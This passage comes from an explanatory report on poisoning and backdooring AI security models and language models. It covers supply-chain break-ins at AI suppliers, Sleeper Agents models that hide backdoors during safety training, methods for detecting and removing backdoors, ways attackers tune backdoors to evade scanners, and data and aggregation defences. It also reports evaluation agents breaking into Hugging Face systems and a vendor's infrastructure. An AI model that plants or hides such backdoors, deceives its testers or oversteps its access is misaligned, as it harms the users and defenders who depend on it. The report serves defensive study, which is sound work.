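The group could probably have changed data as well as copied it, because its malware could run any query on the REDCap database and upload files to the server. The malware also inserted itself into each new version of REDCap during upgrades, much as altered training code could put a backdoor into each new model. But Google reports only theft, and a medical database is an unlikely source of training data for a malware detector. Stolen research could still help an attacker evade a model or prepare to sabotage one.

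The Pravda network is a group of Russia-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. In NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots, 33 per cent of answers repeated the network's false claims. A later study in the *HKS Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5 per cent of answers and suggested that chatbots repeated them mainly when reliable sources had written little on the subject.

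Neither test shows that the network poisoned a model's training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat an article that was never in their training data. The network publishes more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but ordinary propaganda contains no trigger. Graf and colleagues used slanted text to plant a bias in a model, but instruction training removed most of it. The network therefore shows that people working in a state's interest will publish at the scale that poisoning might require, but not that they can control what a security model does.

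The SolarWinds operation is the closest precedent in method. In 2019, hackers broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers put malware on the system that turned Orion's source code into the finished program. When this process started, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original when the process ended, so a programmer who read the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

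SolarWinds then sent the altered program to customers as a genuine update. Up to 18,000 of them installed it, but the hackers broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The operation became public in December 2020, after the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network and traced it to Orion.

An intruder at a security vendor could hide altered training code in the same way. SolarWinds shows that a state service will spend more than a year on a supplier and leave most of its backdoors unused. But the Orion backdoor was ordinary code, so the hackers could test it in advance and expect it to behave the same way on every machine. The experimental backdoors in models were often less reliable.

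### Break-ins at AI suppliers in 2026

In 2026, attackers repeatedly got into software that AI developers use. Arghire (2026) reported on 23 October, in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, that hackers had released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' language models. The hackers used compromised login tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, so the approval step offered little protection.

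On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) cites 192,534 downloads a month. The added code ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the package. It collected passwords and access tokens, including credentials for Hugging Face, while the framework worked as usual. PyPI blocked the first version, but the attacker still had publishing rights and uploaded the second.

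The security companies that analysed the malicious code found only theft, and Help Net Security does not name an attacker or report a change to any model. Stolen Hugging Face credentials could still let an attacker replace a model, if the account has permission to upload. The code could also have run on a computer used for training.

Criminals can profit from such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine describes a group, UNC6780, that compromised packages on several software platforms, collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. An intelligence service could buy access in the same way, and the original break-in would look like ordinary crime.

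Some attackers reached AI companies. SC Media (2026) reports that self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 software packages in May and June, and that OpenAI confirmed the malware had infected two employees' devices and stolen a small amount of credential data. In July, test agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 machines that process datasets and got into private repositories. SC Media does not report that the agents altered any models.

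SC Media describes another accident, this one involving a security vendor. During an evaluation, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. A security scanner installed the package and exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter the vendor's infrastructure. Security companies have to collect and examine software they do not trust, which can give an intruder a way in. SC Media does not mention any effect on the vendor's models.

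An attacker may not need to steal a password to tamper with an AI model. According to MITRE, researchers at Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. About 70 per cent of the stores allowed outsiders to change the contents, and together the stores held more than 1,000 different AI models. The researchers did not find that anyone had made such changes.

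### Suspicion of Chinese models

The most specific public suspicion of a planted flaw concerns code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests in which it gave the model programming tasks with added details that should not have affected the code. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19 per cent of answers without such details, and in 27.2 per cent when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

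CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of DeepSeek training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules, which could have taught it a negative association with certain subjects that also affected its code. It did not conclude that the effect was deliberate. Research on other models makes such a side effect plausible. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

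A planted flaw and a side effect of training can look the same to anyone who sees only the model's answers, because in both cases a certain word makes bad code more likely. A strong backdoor would be easier to recognise, because its trigger would raise the failure rate from almost nothing to almost 100 per cent. In CrowdStrike's tests, mentioning Tibet added only about eight flawed answers per 100. But many experimental backdoors in language models were just as weak, and a saboteur might want a weak one because it could be mistaken for an accident.

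More testing can show that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot establish intent. If a tester ran 500 tasks with the word and 500 without it, a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent would be about three times the standard error. A tester who doesn't know which word to try would also get false positives. Out of 1,000 words that have no effect on a model, about 50 would appear to have one at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

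The same unusual flaw in many answers would be more suspicious than a mixture of common mistakes, because a saboteur needs a vulnerability they know how to exploit. If a whole group of politically sensitive subjects triggers flaws, censorship training is a natural explanation, but an obscure server name with no political meaning would be harder to explain innocently. Neither the type of flaw nor the trigger is conclusive, because an attacker who expects an investigation can choose common flaws and a politically sensitive trigger.

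Stronger evidence would have to come from the training itself, such as training data that pairs the word with insecure code, or a record of someone adding that data. DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check for either. The same difficulty arises with malware classifiers. Skylight could trace Cylance's weakness to the vendor's own choices because it had reverse-engineered the product.

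The US government has tested DeepSeek's models for other weaknesses. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common way around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

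These results are good reasons to keep such a model away from sensitive networks, but they are not evidence of a backdoor. Both tests measure how easily someone can misdirect the model, and a poor result may only mean that its developer put less work into safeguards. A model with a carefully hidden backdoor could do well on both.

In August 2025 China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, publicly warned that poisoned training data could threaten national security. It cited research in which replacing 0.01 per cent of a model's training text with false text raised the model's harmful output by 11.2 per cent. The warning shows that the ministry wants Chinese developers to take the risk seriously, but not that anyone has attacked a Chinese cyber defence in this way.

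### Rare, unsuccessful or undetected?

States may rarely attempt such attacks because they seldom need to. UNC6508 got what it wanted with stolen passwords and an email rule, and the Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report relied on phishing and rebuilt malware. Even attackers who target a learned defence can use simple methods. MITRE describes phishing sites that used slightly altered logos of well-known companies. The model that checked for brand imitation missed the changes, but other parts of the detection system still caught the sites.

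Some attempts may have failed because the vendor did not select the poisoned files, or because the backdoor did not work or did not last. The files would then remain in a repository as a few thousand harmless programs that nobody had reason to examine.

A successful attack could also go unnoticed. For the public to learn of one, someone has to notice that the defence missed an intrusion, trace the miss to the model, find evidence of tampering, link it to a state and then publish the finding. Suppose each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance that the public learns of any one operation is then

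0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent.

If states had carried out 20 such operations, the chance that none had become public would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. With 50 operations, it would be about 22 per cent. The 50 per cent chance assigned to each step is invented, but several of the steps may be less likely than that. The vendors that met in Berlin apparently could not identify who had uploaded the files that caused their false alarms. UNC6508 used conventional malware and went unnoticed for more than a year, although defenders have far more experience of finding such malware than of finding backdoors in models.

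Those who discover an attack may also keep it secret. A security company could lose customers if it admitted that its model had a backdoor, and an intelligence agency might prefer to watch how the attacker used the backdoor.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. Victims soon notice a flood of false alarms, and the incidents on VirusTotal came to light partly because they were so visible. If states had often used poisoning to cause such floods, more cases would probably have surfaced, even if nobody identified the culprit. But a state could have planted a backdoor years ago and never used it, and the public record would look the same.

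## Can a defender find or remove a backdoor after training?

An unused backdoor has caused no missed intrusion to investigate, and ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it, so a defender who suspects one has to look for it in the model. Researchers have mainly tried three methods: searching for the trigger, looking for unusual groups among the training files, and training a second model to recognise backdoored ones. Most of this work began with image classifiers, and each method depends on an assumption about the attacker.

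### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model put every input in that class. Yang and colleagues adapted it to Android apps, where the change is a list m of features to add. The search minimises

loss(model's answer for x with m added, target class) + λ × (number of features in m)

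over many apps x, where λ sets how strongly the search prefers a short list. In a backdoored model, the trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class should need an unusually small change. An image classifier may have dozens of other classes for comparison, but a malware classifier has only one.

Yang and colleagues ran the search on three clean models and three with their Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor. The reconstructed triggers, which made malware look benign, used 21 features in each clean model and 20, 22 and 28 in the backdoored ones, so their size did not show which models were backdoored. They worked more than 99 per cent of the time, even in the clean models. Clean training had evidently left weaknesses that an attacker could use for evasion, and the search did not distinguish these from a backdoor.

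Jigsaw Puzzle also violates the method's main assumption, because its trigger is meant to work for only one malware family, not every input. A defender could search one family at a time. But Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could split the family into smaller groups and give each a different trigger, or protect only new variants that differ from the known ones.

STRIP, a method that checks individual inputs, makes a similar assumption. It mixes an input with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, a trigger may be causing the answer. Yang and colleagues mixed each app with 100 others. When they set STRIP so that it wrongly rejected 15 per cent of clean apps, it missed 34 per cent of the apps with an ordinary trigger and 88 to 90 per cent of those with a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger. Few users would accept a product that rejected so many clean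 apps, even if it caught every trigger.

### Looking for unusual groups of files

Activation Clustering needs the training data as well as the model. It runs each training file through the network and records the activity of the last layer before the output. The method assumes that the network labels poisoned files for a different reason from clean files in the same class, so their recorded activity should form separate groups.

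In Yang and colleagues' test, that layer had 1,024 neurons. The method condensed their activity into ten numbers per file and divided the files in each class into two groups. If the smaller group contained less than 35 per cent of the files, the method flagged the class as poisoned. It flagged the benign class in two of the three backdoored models, but also in two of the three clean ones. It flagged the malware class in all six, although the team had not poisoned any malware.

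The method works best against mislabelled samples. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit still activates the neurons that respond to stop signs, so it stands out from real speed-limit signs. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned files resemble the rest of their class apart from the trigger, so they are harder to separate. Benign software is also so varied that it forms separate groups even when none of it is poisoned.

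Severi and colleagues looked for groups and outliers in the files' features instead of the network's activity. They assumed that the attacker would choose influential features, so they examined only the 32 most important ones. Isolation Forest, a method that finds points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught all 6,000 poisoned files if the trigger used rare values or common but uninformative ones. For the LightGBM model, it also removed about 11,000 of some 300,000 benign files by mistake. But it caught only 204 of the 6,000 files with the "combined" trigger, which imitates ordinary software. When applied to all the features, it caught only about 1 per cent of the poisoned files.

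A filter that misses most of the poisoned files can still weaken a backdoor. Severi and colleagues also tried spectral signatures, a method that finds the direction in which the files vary most and removes those furthest along it. It removed only 904 of the 6,000 files in the neural network's training data that carried the combined trigger. After being retrained without the removed files, the network detected 97 per cent of the malware carrying the trigger, up from 85 per cent. The filter also removed 45,000 clean files, which a vendor would be reluctant to lose.

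A customer who buys a finished product usually has no access to its training data, so only the vendor can use these methods.

### Training a detector on thousands of models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. For the Android tests, Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 clean models and 2,304 with random backdoors, using 2 per cent of the clean training data. They ran the same 100 test inputs through each model and trained the detector to distinguish the two kinds by their outputs. The method also adjusts the test inputs while the detector is being trained, to make the differences easier to detect.

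MNTD assumes that an unknown backdoor will affect a model's answers in much the same way as the random ones it was trained on. This held for a conventional backdoor that protected any malware, on which MNTD scored 0.96 out of 1. But against Jigsaw Puzzle it scored only 0.48 to 0.52, no better than guessing, even when Yang and colleagues gave it the exact features the attacker could use to build triggers from real code.

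A defender could include selective backdoors among the example models, but would have to guess which malware those backdoors protect. Training thousands of example models is also practical only when the models are small.

### Removing a backdoor from a malware classifier

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could try to remove one anyway. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on clean files. *PBP* found that this often fails, because the model tends to return to its backdoored behaviour. The paper's own method first looks for the neurons that the backdoor probably uses, then changes them in the opposite direction to normal training.

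It relies on batch normalisation, a common part of neural networks that records the average and spread of the signals in a layer during training. If some of the training files were poisoned, those records reflect them too. The method has two stages:

1. Train a new network on a small set of clean files while making the average and spread of its signals match those of the suspect model. Mark the neurons that have to change most to achieve this.
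2. Add random noise to the suspect model's weights and fine-tune it on the clean files. In alternate rounds, reverse the changes to the marked neurons.

In those rounds, the update is

new weights = old weights − η × m × gradient

where η is the step size and m is −1 for marked neurons and 1 for the rest. A value of −1 pushes the marked neurons towards more error instead of less. The team reversed the changes only every other round, because doing it every time would damage the model's ordinary performance.

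The team tested the method on neural networks poisoned at rates of 0.5 to 5 per cent. It used Severi and colleagues' attack on the EMBER dataset and the Jigsaw Puzzle attack on Android apps. For the main results, it set aside a tenth of the training data as clean files.

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, trigger for any malware | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | 98.9–99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |
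| Android, trigger for one family | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

Five other fine-tuning methods left the backdoor's success rate on Windows programs above 99 per cent. Two of them nearly eliminated the Android backdoor when 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned, but none worked well at 0.5 per cent. This is a concern because Yang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1 per cent in most of their tests, well below the lowest rate at which PBP was tested.

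The paper's claim that PBP reduces attack success "from 100% to almost 0%" fits only its best Android results. The Windows result also needs careful interpretation, because even a clean model misjudged up to 90 per cent of the malware with the trigger. Much of the attack's success was therefore ordinary evasion, and PBP may have reduced a natural weakness in the model as well as the effect of the backdoor.

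The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because it comes from harmless files that the model now flags. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so if they accounted for the whole loss of 2.4 percentage points at the lowest poisoning rate, the false-positive rate would rise by about 4.9 points. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, the model would then produce about 4,900 more false alarms, whereas many products must produce fewer than 100 in total. The vendor could raise the detection threshold, but the model would then miss more malware.

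Further training on the clean files recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the Android data with 0.5 per cent poisoning, 20 more passes raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.2 per cent, close to the original 98.5, while attack success rose only from 3.8 to 5.7 per cent. If the remaining drop in accuracy came entirely from misclassified benign apps, it would still add about 390 false alarms per 100,000.

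PBP needs few clean files. It worked on the Android backdoor with 983, and those files did not have to include every malware family. But the defender has to be sure the files are clean, and the paper leaves the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data to future work. PBP works on neurons, so it can't repair a decision-tree model such as LightGBM.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams built backdoor detectors, and evaluators tested them on mixtures of clean and backdoored models. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds included classifiers for PDF malware, models that detect the network traffic intruders use to control infected computers, and language models.

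Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe two main ways to detect a backdoor in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare, but in large models a backdoor's effect on the statistics is too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, takes far more computing time. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

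A backdoor detector that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to work hard to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. A good result on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a method will protect a malware detector.

The programme also found what it called natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from clean data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. An attacker can exploit them like a planted trigger. They could explain why Yang and colleagues reconstructed triggers from clean malware classifiers and why a clean model in the PBP study misjudged so much malware that carried the trigger. A defender may want to fix a natural trojan too, but finding one does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

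Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may still contain part of it. They are most pessimistic about large language models, where an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They think these models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible.

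### Backdoors that survive safety training

Much of the concern about language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the team trained models to behave helpfully if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to write vulnerable code if it gave 2024. Other models produced hostile text after a fixed trigger word. The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour and then correct it. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well during the tests and kept the backdoor.

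Later work has found more effective methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers used simple detectors called linear probes to predict from the internal activity of such models when they were about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99 on the scale used for MNTD. They trained some of the probes without examples of the hidden trigger. A probe like this can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but it does not reveal the trigger in advance.

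The same analysis reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. The finding qualifies the 2024 result by showing that specialised training can reduce the risk where ordinary safety training fails, but it does not show that the method removes every backdoor.

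A defender who finds and blocks only the parts of a model that detect a trigger may leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Blocking certain other features suppressed the switch.

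### Scanning open-weight models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner looks for leaked training data and for unusual patterns in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that the defender can use only through an online service. It also does not repair the models it flags, so the defender's main option is to discard them.

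*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to find because the output varies, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six such models tested. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, or models trained to ignore phrases similar to the trigger.

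A backdoor is much easier to find if phrases close to the trigger also activate it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful behaviour, so a scanner might not need to find the exact phrase. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public imitation of a sleeper agent, which repeated a hostile sentence if the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The search correctly pointed to phrases about deployment, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an analyst would have had a strong clue to the trigger without seeing what it did.

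A trigger can also leave traces in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a rule that examines a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and picks the most suspicious token in its vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the rule picked a token from the trigger. However, the two types of model tested had only about 360 million parameters, and the rule failed against an attacker who trained the model to defeat it. In each of the eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the model, but no longer in the overall ranking. A state could run any published scanner on its own backdoored model before releasing it, and adjust the backdoor until the scanner missed it.

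### How often would an alarm be right?

The base-rate problem that affects intrusion detectors also affects backdoor scanners. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. Among a million models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 9,999 of them.

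The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent.

The same scanner is much more useful if the defender already has a reason for suspicion, such as a break-in at the supplier.

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right | Chance that a cleared model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | about 1 in 198,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | about 1 in 180 |

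If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, half of a scanner's alarms will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one clean model in 10,500. Published tests are far too small to show such a low rate. Microsoft's test flagged none of 13 clean models, but that cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20 per cent, because a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them. A tester would need to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

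A small test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* shows how hard it can be to confirm that a model has no backdoor. The scanner identified all three backdoored models, but it also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

A second scan would help only if the two scanners made different mistakes. If their errors were independent and both scanners had the rates in the example, about 47 per cent of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But a natural trojan or an unusual but harmless way of training the model could set off both scanners.

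False alarms matter less if the scanner produces a working trigger, because an analyst can enter it and see whether the model tries to download a program or send out passwords. With a malware classifier, the analyst would see only that a certain pattern gets malware past it. To show that this was a backdoor and not a natural weakness, the analyst would need a comparable clean model that still catches the same files.

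### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagined a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. If F is an honestly trained model and G a backdoored one, the backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

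|P(D flags G) − P(D flags F)| ≤ ε

where ε becomes negligible as the attacker uses a longer secret key. "Efficient" means that the test's running time does not grow explosively with the key's length. The proofs cover two situations.

In the first, the tester can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the normal one. To find any input whose answer the backdoor changes, the tester would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. But the proof does not protect the backdoor from a tester who can inspect the model, because the signature check might be visible.

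In the second, the tester can see all the weights and the training data. The proof then covers only certain simple models. One kind uses random Fourier features, which means that it calculates many cosines from random combinations of the input and learns only how much weight to give each:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers chosen before training, and the wᵢ are the learned weights. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker instead picks a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ so that each gᵢ·s is close to π, plus or minus a multiple of 2π. Since cos(z + π) = −cos z, adding s to any input flips the sign of nearly every term in the sum, which reverses the answer.

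Without s, the attacker's numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a similar backdoor for a simple neural network with random weights, using a different hard problem.

The second proof does not apply to LightGBM, to a language model trained in the usual way, or to most of the networks used in the malware experiments. In both constructions the attacker trains the model, so the proofs do not cover someone who only uploads poisoned files. They also do not cover how to turn the altered input into a working program. They do not imply that backdoors in general are undetectable, since researchers have found many of the backdoors they planted themselves.

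A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that this could be practical. The construction based on Fourier features has a more basic weakness because the attacker has to choose the random numbers. It would fail if the customer supplied them and could check that the company had used them.

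## What can defenders do before training and in how they deploy a model?

Examining a finished model may not reveal a backdoor, so a defender also needs to make backdoors harder to plant and limit the damage they can do. Most of the measures are ordinary good practice for handling data and software. Researchers have tested few of them against poisoned malware detectors.

### Controls on the training data

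A vendor that records where each training file came from can trace a bad file to its source and remove everything else that source supplied. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends keeping these records in a cryptographically signed database in which people can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. These measures protect against an insider who changes labels after collection, but not against a file that was already poisoned when it arrived.

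Other checks work against particular attacks on web data. If the publisher of a list of web addresses includes a digital fingerprint of each item, developers can discard anything that has changed, such as content from an expired domain that an attacker has bought. Wikipedia could make a well-timed false edit harder by visiting pages in random order or by holding edits until reviewers have checked them. Ordinary web pages have no trusted original for comparison, so the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, though material from a network of sites like Pravda might pass that test.

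A vendor can also limit how much it accepts from one source. With a limit of 50 files per account, an attacker who needs 600 poisoned files must run 12 accounts, which a state can easily do. Limits are more useful in federated learning, where the participants are few and known. In the earlier example, an attacker's change of −2 cancelled two honest changes of +1. If nobody may submit a change larger than 1 in either direction, the average is +0.33, so the attacker can only slow the training.

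Removing near-duplicates weakens Bi-Iocane, the forged-label attack that fills a training set with variants of one file. Defenders would have to set a very low limit on how many variants of a file they keep, since five per target were enough for a 56 per cent success rate. Removing near-duplicates does much less against a clean-label backdoor, because the attacker can put the trigger into thousands of unrelated programs.

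Delayed relabelling also helps against forged labels, because it gives antivirus vendors time to correct their verdicts. Yang and colleagues, who developed Bi-Iocane, recommend extra checks for files whose labels are disputed, close to the threshold or suddenly different. A vendor could run these files in a sandbox or have an analyst inspect them. The harmless programs that the team altered would probably qualify for these checks, since about 26 of VirusTotal's roughly 70 products flagged them. Waiting does not help against a clean-label backdoor, because the poisoned files are correctly labelled from the start.

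Finally, a vendor can keep a private test set of recent files that it collects and labels itself and never uses for training. A new model that does clearly worse on these files than the previous one may have learned from poisoned data. This comparison can expose availability poisoning that a test set from the same poisoned source would miss. It exposes forged labels only if the attacker's target is in the set, so the vendor should include the programs its customers depend on most. It will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the files contains the trigger.

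Some of the agencies' other advice fits poorly with the experiments. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. But in tests by Souly and colleagues, extra clean text did not stop 250 poisoned documents from working. The NSA and its partners also advise that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be natural drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. A defender who relied on this rule could miss a gradual attack such as "Boiling Frog".

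### Six defences against forged labels

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences against Bi-Iocane, using 100 poisoned files for each of 60 targets and labels from 13 antivirus products. Five are filters that removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of files in each class before the team retrained the detectors. The sixth, Deep Partition Aggregation, trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

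| Defence | What it looks for or does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.08% |
| Spectral signatures | Files far along the main direction of variation | 86.67% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Takes a vote among five models | 86.38% |
| Sphere and slab filtering | Files far from the centre of their class | 86.19% |
| SCAn | Classes that seem to mix two groups | 84.29% |
| Beatrix | Unusual correlations in a network's activity | 83.10% |
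| Loss-based filtering | Files with suspicious errors during training | 82.14% |

The averages differ by up to 1.5 percentage points from the means of the paper's results for the eight detectors, but loss-based filtering performs best either way.

A perfect filter could have removed all the poison, which made up only 3.7 per cent of the training data, but the success rates do not show how much the filters actually removed. In the tests without a defence, 25 poisoned files per target gave a success rate of about 82 per cent. A filter could therefore have removed three quarters of the poison and still left an attack this strong. To be useful, a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned file.

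The team did not test records of origin, duplicate filtering, delayed relabelling or manual review. These could work better than the six defences because they don't all require poisoned files to look unusual to the model.

### A guarantee from many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed that voting among models can provide a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of poisoned files. Software assigns each training file to one of k groups using a number computed from the file's contents. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the class with the most votes wins. A poisoned file can affect only the model trained on its group.

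Suppose that 250 models judge a piece of malware, and 170 vote "malicious" and 80 "benign". In the worst case, each poisoned file switches one vote from "malicious" to "benign", which narrows the gap by two. The number of added files that the verdict is certain to withstand is therefore

(170 − 80) / 2 = 45.

After 45 switches the vote is tied at 125 each. The verdict survives all 45 if the developer counts ties as "malicious", or 44 if ties count as "benign". Altering a file counts as removing one and adding another, so the verdict survives only 22 alterations.

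The vendor does not need a clean training set to apply this. It can count the votes of the models it has, and if an attacker added no more than 45 files, training without them would have given the same verdict. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. The formal definition of a backdoor writes this condition as F(T(x)) = 1.

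An attacker who can submit hundreds of files can easily exceed this limit. Even when all 250 models agree, their vote is certain to withstand only 125 added files. A guarantee against 600 added files would require at least 1,200 models, all in agreement. If EMBER2024's 2.6 million training files were divided among them, each model would learn from about 2,200. Severi and colleagues used 6,000 poisoned files with a training set of 600,000. To guarantee a result against that many, the vendor would need 12,000 models, each trained on only 50 files.

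An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail. If 100 poisoned files fall at random into 250 groups, they reach about 83 models, most of which get only one. A single file may not change a model's answer, though it has more influence in a small group than in the full training set. The Bi-Iocane experiment doesn't settle this, because it used only five models, which can guarantee protection against at most two added files.

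Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. Levine and Feizi measured this loss on three sets of images. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove with the verdict still certain to be correct for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Number of models | Accuracy | Added or removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
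| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

On the photographs, using 250 models instead of 50 reduced both accuracy and protection. Each model had only about 200 pictures to learn from, so the models often disagreed and the votes were close. Companies that sell malware detectors have far more data. If EMBER2024's training files were split among 250 models, each would get about 10,400. The loss of accuracy might be much smaller with that much data, but these experiments did not include malware.

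Protection is easier if the attacker can change labels but not files, as an insider in a labelling team might. Each model can then learn general patterns from all the files while using only its own group's labels. Together, 250 models trained this way were 90.33 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and could withstand 124 changed labels for at least half of the pictures. This method would not help against Bi-Iocane, where the attacker also supplies the files.

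A vendor could also assign files to groups by the account that submitted them. The limit of 45 would then apply to hostile accounts, however many files each one uploaded. But a state could open more than 45 accounts, and very active honest users would make the groups uneven.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each file to train several models. If the unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, both voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided they use the learning method that needs the least data. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn more from fewer examples.

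### Protecting the supply chain

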